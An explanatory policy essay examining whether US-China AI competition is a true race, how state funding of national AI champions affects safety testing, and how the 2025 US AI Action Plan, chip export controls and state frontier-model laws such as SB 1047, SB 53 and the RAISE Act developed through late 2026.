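# Is AI competition between the United States and other states a race, and what does state investment in national AI companies do to responsible development?

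## What counts as a race, a national champion and responsible development

Companies in the United States build most of the world's frontier models, the general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Their closest foreign competitors are in China. Both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength and support domestic companies. American officials usually call this competition a race, as the Trump administration did in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, also takes "a global AI race" as its starting point.

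The word "race" matters for policy because, in a race, a safety rule that slows domestic companies helps the rival, and public money for those companies is a cost of staying ahead. Neither is necessarily true in other kinds of competition.

### Three conditions for a race

A race, in the strict sense, is a competition in which the parties pursue the same goal, arriving first brings a lasting advantage, and each speeds up because of the others. A marathon meets all three conditions. Two bakeries on the same street want the same customers, and each opens earlier because the other does, but opening first brings no lasting advantage because customers can switch bakeries the next day.

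The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 followed the same pattern. *AI Race*, by Prasad and Welch, recounts that Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet, and that Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906, faster and more heavily armed than any other battleship, set off a new round of building. Each side built ships because the other did. This was an arms race, a contest between states in military capability driven by each side's fear of the other, but it fails the second condition because neither side could make a lead permanent.

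Prasad and Welch draw a different lesson from it. They call such a contest an "indefinite race", which has no finish line but in which falling behind at any moment is dangerous. They worry that a brief Chinese lead in AI might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan before the lead disappeared, much as Japanese leaders in late 1941 thought their opportunity was running out. That is a reason not to fall behind, but a weaker reason to reach any particular capability first. The argument also holds only if a short lead in AI would be visible and usable in war.

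Competitors in AI may not share a goal. One may be trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Another may mainly want cheaper models in its factories and hospitals. Both would spend heavily on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs), so spending alone does not show that they share a goal. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond AGI.

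Most of the argument is about the second condition. For most inventions, the advantage of being first has been modest. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Edison rich without changing the balance of power and which every developed country now has. Those who expect AI to be different often argue that it could give the leader a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. A superintelligent system might, for example, disable an adversary's military communications. Or AI might speed up AI research, so that a lead of a few months kept widening.

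Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, answer that knowledge leaks, and that a leader's progress helps its pursuers. When the American company OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek also built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning its trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and modify it.

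The two authors concede that some leads last. Only a few makers have mastered stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, even after decades, because both depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. A country's lead in chips could therefore last much longer than its lead in models. The sources disagree about self-improving AI. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to let rivals catch up. Rendall and colleagues think the first stages of the feedback loop are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, a country with a wide lead in AI could still be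 unable to disarm its rival.

How much it matters to come first depends on the setting as well as the technology. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, writes that the Second World War would surely have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

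The third condition is reciprocity. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes competition that is "genuinely reciprocal" from "parallel modernization", in which two states buy the same technology at the same time for their own reasons. Telling them apart requires knowing what each state would have done without the other, which nobody can observe directly. Talk of a race can also turn parallel modernization into reciprocal competition, if each government reads the other's investment as hostile and invests more in response.

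### Companies, economies and armed forces

The term "AI race" covers three competitions, and people often use evidence about one in arguments about another. In one, companies compete for customers, staff and investment. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes profit as the motive for this competition and treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. A high score on a public test of AI models is evidence about this commercial competition, but it is weak evidence about whether a country's economy or army has become stronger.

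National economies compete over longer periods, mostly through how widely they use technology. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He notes that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, but rose only 7 per cent in Russia, which was slow to industrialise. Faster growth later brought military strength, but it came from adopting machines across many industries over decades rather than from inventing one of them first.

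Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more states raise military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace counts growth above 10 per cent a year as abnormal, against a historical norm of 4 to 5 per cent. Scharre found that AI did not meet this definition, based on an estimate that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is old and shows the level of spending rather than its growth, so it cannot settle whether an arms race exists in 2026. Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, which can be dangerous at any level of spending.

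The competitions can merge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which some races were strictly between companies, some were between companies with state backing, and a large minority were directly between states, which often had to nationalise companies to take part. The games show what informed players find plausible, but not how likely it is in the real world. They suggest that how a government supports its companies helps determine which of the three competitions is under way.

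### National champions and the forms of state support

Industrial policy is government action to develop chosen industries. A national champion is a company that a government favours with money, contracts or protection because it serves national aims. *Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), from the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, stresses that a government can have an industrial policy without creating champions. For example, a tax credit open to every company that does research creates none. Brazil's aircraft maker Embraer was a champion. The state founded it in 1969, subsidised it, favoured it in public purchasing and sold it in 1994, when it was on its way to becoming a leading exporter. Hyundai in South Korea had similar help. The OECD paper nevertheless judged the general case for champions weak, because governments choose badly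 and because many innovations come from new companies, which are kept out when governments protect established ones.

State investment, meaning public money put into companies directly or through state-backed funds, is one kind of support a government can give. The table lists the main kinds and the effects each could have, given how it works.

| Form of support | What the government does | How it could change speed | How it could change care |
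|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Gives money that the company need not repay | Pays for compute and staff | Can fund testing; a spending deadline can cut testing short |
| Loan or guarantee | Lends cheaply, or covers a lender's losses | Lets the company build data centres earlier | Repayments add pressure to sell soon; the contract can require safeguards |
| Equity stake | Buys shares | Supplies capital with no repayment date | Can bring a vote on risky decisions; also gives the state a profit motive in a company it regulates |
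| Guidance fund | Invests state money, in China, and draws in private capital | Multiplies the public contribution | Depends on whether fund managers look at safety or only at growth |
| Procurement | Buys the company's products | Guarantees income | A contract can demand tests; an urgent order can waive them |
| Cheap energy or land | Lowers the cost of data centres | Allows more computing for the same money | Little direct effect |
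| Trade protection | Taxes or excludes foreign products | Secures a home market, but weakens the spur to improve | Eases the rush to release; leaves customers fewer alternatives to a careless supplier |

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, equipment or technology abroad. They aim to slow a rival and do not directly fund domestic companies.

Most evidence on how state support affects speed comes from outside frontier AI. The OECD (2026) tracked grants, tax concessions and below-market finance to 525 large industrial firms from 2005 to 2024. It linked subsidies to about 22 per cent of the market share that growing firms gained, and to 60 per cent for Chinese firms, but found no significant gains in productivity or profitability. Zhu and Guo dispute this account of China in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. Using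 data on more than 5,300 listed companies, they argue that profits, internal cash and share sales now drive China's newer industries more than cheap credit does. Neither study is about AI laboratories, but the OECD result shows why a growing market share is poor evidence that state money has made a company technically better.

Guidance funds are the form of state investment for which there are data specific to AI. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,863 of these funds, which invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023, about 23 per cent of it in AI firms. A government agency typically manages the fund and can veto its investments, while state-owned companies and banks contribute part of the capital. The funds chose AI firms with fewer software products than those private investors chose, but these firms then increased their software output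 faster. When a firm had both kinds of investor, the government fund usually invested first. This is consistent with state backing speeding companies up, though the funds may have been good at picking firms that were about to grow. The study relies on an official register that counts 1.4 million Chinese firms as AI firms, so very few of them are near the frontier. Counting software products also does not show how carefully firms developed them.

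The most suggestive evidence on care comes from Chinese factories and mines. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, by Fisman and Wang, compared industrial companies with and without a former senior official among their top executives. From 2008 to 2013, 0.084 workers per 1,000 died on the job each year in the connected companies, against 0.024 in the others, according to NBER's summary, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. Fisman and Wang conclude that connections shield a company from safety regulators. The link was weaker in provinces where a regulator's promotion depended on meeting safety targets. Political connections differ from state money, and workplace deaths are easier to count than badly tested AI models. Still, the study identifies a way closeness to the state can reduce care without any foreign rival, and suggests that tying regulators' promotions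 to safety may limit the damage.

### The two speeds in responsible development

Responsible development here means that safeguards, testing and oversight keep up with what the systems can do. A company can meet this standard while developing quickly if its safeguards improve as fast as its systems' capabilities. Developing slowly is not enough if the company does no testing.

Suppose a company needs four months to train a model and two to test it. A grant that halves the training time brings the release forward by two months and leaves the two months of testing intact. If the same grant also requires a launch three months after work begins, only one month remains for testing. The amount of money is the same in both cases, so the deadline causes the cut in testing. A government could also speed up safety work directly by paying for safety research or public testing laboratories. However,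 money cannot speed up every safeguard, because some tests need months of observation and some failures have no reliable remedy yet.

### Four questions, and a caution about cause

Four questions keep these matters apart in any particular case:

1. Do the competitors want the same thing?
2. Does arriving first bring a lasting advantage?
3. Who pays, and on what conditions?
4. What happened to safety measures or standards, and was competition the cause?

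The standards in the fourth question include technical standards, which are agreed specifications or test methods. These are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The second half of that question is the hardest part of the list to answer, because a safety measure can weaken during a competition for reasons unrelated to the competition.

Scharre discusses the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline, so the case is better evidence about the effects of conditions attached to public money than about racing with a military rival.

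AI companies may drop a safeguard for reasons unrelated to China, such as that it costs too much, works badly or annoys customers. A new government may also object to regulation on principle. Even a company that is hurrying to beat a competitor may have in mind one in its own city rather than one in China. Arbel and Tokson add that the race can serve as "a convenient alibi" for laboratories that would have neglected safety anyway. A public statement that cites China is therefore weak evidence that competition with China caused the decision. Internal records from the time would be stronger evidence, as would a change that closely followed a rival's advance, or a comparison with similar companies that faced no such rival and kept their safeguards.

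## The 2025 US AI Action Plan and the argument for American leadership

The Trump administration set out its case for treating AI as a race on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, also titled "Winning the Race". Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI, and that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

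That premise is about the size of a country's AI ecosystem, not about who builds a powerful system first. A country could build one first and still have fewer users, data centres and companies than its rival a few years later. The plan names no capability that would count as a finish line. Its premise would describe a race in the strict sense only if a large ecosystem were also hard to overtake. It might be, because programmers write software for the chips they already use, customers buy the chips that run that software, and switching becomes more expensive each year. The officials did not make this argument and instead cited the space race as their precedent. Axios, in *AI's global race in the dark*, points out that the space race was inconclusive. The Soviet Union put the first person in space, the United States reached the Moon first, and both then gave up further human exploration for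 decades.

### What the plan replaced and what it proposes

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's main order on AI, issued in October 2023. It had required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for the AI Action Plan. *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, contrasts the Biden order's emphasis on safeguards and government capacity with the plan's reliance on markets.

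Competition with China was only one reason for the repeal. In the plan, the White House objected that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and cited Vice President JD Vance's view that heavy regulation protects established companies. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order, partly because the party thought it imposed left-wing ideas. The administration would probably have dropped the reporting requirement even without a foreign rival.

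The plan covers innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. To speed up innovation, the government would look for federal rules to repeal, review consumer-protection and competition cases that might burden AI companies, and promote open-weight models. For infrastructure, it would shorten environmental reviews, offer federal land for data centres, and expand the electricity grid. Abroad, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it would help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models, and software to allies. It would also oppose Chinese influence in standards bodies and enforce export controls more strictly.

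Private companies pay for most of this. The government mainly contributes land, faster permits, research grants and export finance; its purchases of company shares were separate. Agencies would restrict AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective, and chip factories with federal grants would no longer have to meet "extraneous policy requirements". But in the plan's clearest case of using public money to secure a safeguard, any institution with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the genetic sequence and the customer, which makes it harder to obtain the parts of a dangerous virus. The White House wanted to enforce this requirement rather than rely on promises.

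The proposals on testing are broader but weaker. In the sections that AGORA reprints, the AI Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to explain models' outputs, control models and make them resistant to attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would work with developers to find out whether frontier models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also search Chinese models for backdoors. Other agencies would write security standards for data centres and prepare for AI failures that disrupt essential services. None of this requires a company to test a model before releasing it, or to hold back one that fails. The government would learn more about the risks, but the safeguards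 would depend on companies' cooperation.

### The case for leadership, premise by premise

The officials asserted that America must win but did not argue the point at length. Other advocates have, and the strongest form of their case has four premises: AI gives great power to whoever leads in it; the leader keeps the advantage; the main rival is an authoritarian state that funds its own companies; and private firms move fastest under light regulation. If all four are true, a rule that slows American companies risks giving lasting power to that rival. Opponents of AI safety bills have used the argument in this way.

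The evidence that AI confers power is strong. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people five minutes. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes, and newer models can complete much longer ones. The study also cites expert warnings that AI could carry out cyberattacks by itself or help more people make biological weapons.

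AI capability becomes national power only when companies, hospitals and armed forces use it, as Scharre argued from the history of industrialisation. The AI Action Plan partly supports this view, identifying the bottleneck as slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, rather than a shortage of models or tools.

How long the leader keeps its advantage depends on what the lead consists of. Egan and colleagues put the American share of the world's compute at 74.4 per cent, and American private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion, almost 12 times China's. A rival would need years to match American data centres. The lead in models is shorter. Axios reported in July 2025 that most experts put it at between a few months and a couple of years, and argued that new methods spread too quickly for such a lead to mean much. The AI Action Plan similarly acknowledges that the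 dangers in American frontier models are likely to be a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future". On that view, a lead gives the leader time but does not last unless self-improving AI widens it.

China's government is authoritarian, which gives people in democracies a good reason to want their own side ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, relied on this when he argued for chip controls in early 2025. Axios quotes him describing DeepSeek as "beholden to an authoritarian government that has committed human rights violations". But a government can use AI to watch its own citizens even if its companies are behind, so an American lead would prevent only some of the harm.

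The other claim, that China's companies run on state money, is partly true. Guidance funds invested about $210 billion in Chinese AI firms over the decade to mid-2023, based on figures that Beraja and colleagues collected. American private investors spent about half as much in 2024 alone. This comparison leaves out the Chinese state's other forms of support, but it shows that American companies are not short of money compared with their subsidised rivals. Beijing's own AI plan is better evidence of what it wants to achieve with that support than American descriptions are.

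Advocates of light regulation can point to the record of companies in AI. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, as Egan and colleagues note, but companies have led the development of modern AI. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025. However, American companies also released almost twice as many notable models as Chinese companies in 2024, when Biden's order was in force all year. The United States kept its lead under an order that the White House called onerous, though the order required little of companies and a stricter law might have weakened that lead. The plan's signatories also blamed slow adoption in fields such as healthcare on distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. If they were right, some rules would speed up the use of AI.

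### Reaching powerful AI first, or supplying the world

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what winning means. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage and that the United States and its allies had to reach it first. He added that a healthy lead would let them slow down at dangerous moments to get safety right. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay from the same year, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain at least a temporary advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would develop AI quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that joined. Officials under Biden held similar views. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September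 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

Sacks has stressed a different goal, that the world should run on American technology. The measure of success is then the market share of American chips and models. In a White House (2025) release about the Action Plan, Rubio likewise wanted to ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". Chris Lehane of OpenAI, quoted by Axios, expected the winner to build "the AI rails for the world". This is closer to competition between companies and economies than to a race with a finish line.

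The two goals lead to opposite policies on selling chips to China. Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to buy 100,000 advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Someone whose goal is to reach powerful AI first would want the United States to refuse the sale, even though Nvidia would lose revenue. They would reason that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute and that Chinese factories cannot yet make enough chips as good as Nvidia's, so the sale would give the company computing power it could not get elsewhere and help it narrow the American lead.

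Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the United States should sell chips to China, because market share matters most if the world is to run on American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest in this. China has a large share of the world's AI developers. Huang reasons that if they use Nvidia's chips, they write software for those chips, which makes the chips more useful to everyone else. If they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they turn to Huawei, its main Chinese rival, and their money pays for better Huawei chips that can compete in other countries too. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes his remark from April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". His opponents in Washington wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power.

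Much of this disagreement is about timing. If a decisive AI system is two years away, Huawei's sales in 2035 hardly matter. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, then delaying one Chinese model by a few months achieves little, while losing a large market could do lasting damage. The case for selling also depends on Chinese buyers continuing to choose American chips. If Beijing means to replace those chips as soon as it can, selling them adds to China's compute but wins few lasting customers.

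The Action Plan contains both goals. In AGORA's text, the government would offer allies the full range of American AI and deny advanced compute to "foreign adversaries". The administration's practice already differed from this. It had halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 but reversed itself three months later, around the time it published the plan. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) explains that the administration told Nvidia it could again sell the H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits.

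### Chip exports to China in late 2026

The Biden administration introduced the controls on 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule with which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later. Since late 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed an American licence to receive advanced chips in any other country. The Biden administration added wider requirements in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. It kept the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad and confirmed it in May 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

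In January 2026 the administration opened the Chinese market to a much stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for applications from sellers in the United States, which officials had previously refused by default. The seller must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must prevent unauthorised users from accessing them remotely. Sales of any one product to China may not exceed half of that product's sales for use in the United States. The policy is a compromise between the two goals, since Nvidia keeps Chinese customers while the cap is meant to keep China's computing capacity below America's. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through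 the United States, which gives it a financial interest in sales to China.

Officials approved many sales, but few chips arrived at first. A House committee found that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives the largest named approval as 150,000 chips, for the Chinese internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries. In July a Commerce official described exports to date as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October.

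By then Beijing had become an obstacle too. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because China had not approved large-scale imports. The Chinese government wanted to reduce its companies' dependence on American technology, even though they were short of compute. This weakens the case for selling, which depends on Chinese developers continuing to use American chips. Refusing a licence also makes less difference than its supporters assume while Beijing blocks the same chips.

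Policy tightened again in November 2026, after Huang resigned in a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres abroad. *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a statement in which officials said the rule was meant to prevent the use of third countries to get round existing limits. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that sellers need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and have 90 days to obtain them for sales already under way.

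A day later Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the proper restrictions were now in place, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang three days later. As of early December 2026, the United States still presumes it will refuse China the most advanced chips and still considers licences for the H200, but Nvidia is shipping none there. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China anyway.

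Congress may go further. The House has already passed RASA, a bill on remote access to chips, and *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) describes an incoming Democratic-led Congress ready to tighten controls while the White House wants steady relations with Beijing. So far, the United States does not seem to have pursued either goal consistently. It opened H200 sales to China after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, and it tightened controls after a scandal. Neither change closely followed an advance by a Chinese laboratory, although one would expect that if each side were mainly reacting to the other's progress.

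### Managing risk as a way to stay ahead

Some supporters of American leadership think safety measures help AI progress. Egan and colleagues share the administration's aim and its dislike of heavy regulation, but they call risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". They argue that a serious AI disaster would turn the public against the technology and could hold back American AI for years, as they believe the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades. They think companies need help to prevent such a disaster, because companies lack expertise in national security and have too little commercial reason to protect the national interest. They also think the government cannot wait for proof of danger, because effective protection takes time to develop.

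They regard the Action Plan as a solid foundation that leaves open who would have the authority and money to carry it out. They would make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly, protect employees who report dangers, and rehearse with companies how to respond to AI accidents. They would also have the White House prepare a scheme for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails. If used, it would restore some of what Trump removed when he revoked Biden's order.

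The nuclear precedent partly supports Egan and colleagues, though rising construction costs contributed to the industry's decline along with accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after the accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor. If AI is similar, American care alone cannot protect American companies from a backlash, because the disaster could happen in China. Even a committed competitor therefore has a selfish reason to help its rival avoid accidents, and Egan and colleagues recommend exchanging incident response methods with adversaries.

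Their argument is more convincing for measures that take little time or money, such as emergency drills, than for a test that delays a release by months while a competitor is close behind. How much delay is acceptable depends on the goal. A hospital choosing between two suppliers has reason to prefer the better-tested system, so careful testing can help a country that wants the world to use its technology. In a contest to reach superintelligence first, months of testing reduce the leader's advantage, although Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because it could allow time for such pauses.

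## The race with China as an argument against US safety laws, 2024 to 2026

In American legislatures, the case for US leadership in AI mostly appears as a warning that safety rules would give China the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), made an early version of this argument to the Senate in 2018, when he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so since 2024 companies and investors have mostly used the argument against state laws, especially in California and New York.

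### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure they could shut the model down. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum fine at 10 per cent of that computing cost, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. A State Assembly committee analysis called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

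The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which managed $42 billion, set up a website opposing California's SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the firm used the site to claim the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and to give Californians a form letter to send to their representatives.

Competition with China was one of many objections to California's SB 1047. Fortune (2024) lists others, including vague wording, legal liability for what customers did with a model, and harm to start-ups and open-source developers. Prominent AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill. The Nation (2024) accused some industry leaders of misleading the public about it. One claim was that founders could go to jail over innocent paperwork mistakes. Eight industry groups and think tanks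 also asked for a veto in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, which ends with a warning against following Europe and undercutting California's own lead in AI.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it regulated models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI.

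Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation, which suggests that he had the state's industry in mind. A veto message can leave out reasons, so the claim about China may have influenced him privately. But politicians in both parties talked openly about beating China, and Newsom had no obvious motive to hide that concern if it had decided the matter.

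### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom announced along with the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state design better safeguards. Their recommendations shaped SB 53, a second bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Three months later, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to the California law.

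| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over $100 million in training compute | Very large training run and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write one before training | Publish one | Publish one |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
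| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The main change was from requiring precautions to requiring companies to disclose them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. New York's legislature had wanted to go further and bar the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's agreement with the legislature removed that provision and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

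### The attempt to override the states

OpenAI made the argument nationally in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its coming AI Action Plan. The company wanted federal pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) and offered voluntary cooperation with the government in return. Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and in connection with every policy proposal, according to Transformer. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, expand government use of AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data.

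Few in Washington disputed that the United States was in an AI race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties at a hearing in May 2025. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

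That agreement did not produce a law. The House voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were looking for support for similar language in November. Congress then passed the annual defence bill, the bill most likely to include that language, without it.

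In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump described the country as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and said that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws would also lose some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

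An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the administration's later attempts to override state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state ones. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

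The pressure may have worked in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The original law dealt with discrimination by organisations that use AI, such as schools and employers, rather than dangerous frontier models, and Colorado's politicians had been arguing over its cost for two years. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that other states were passing more AI laws six months after Trump's order.

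In Congress, supporters of pre-emption have started to offer federal safety rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Mollenkamp, 2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It also reports that Trump had signed an order days before to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

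Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two committees. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 and RAISE deal with two of these three areas. But on 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a "floor", which would let more protective state laws survive.

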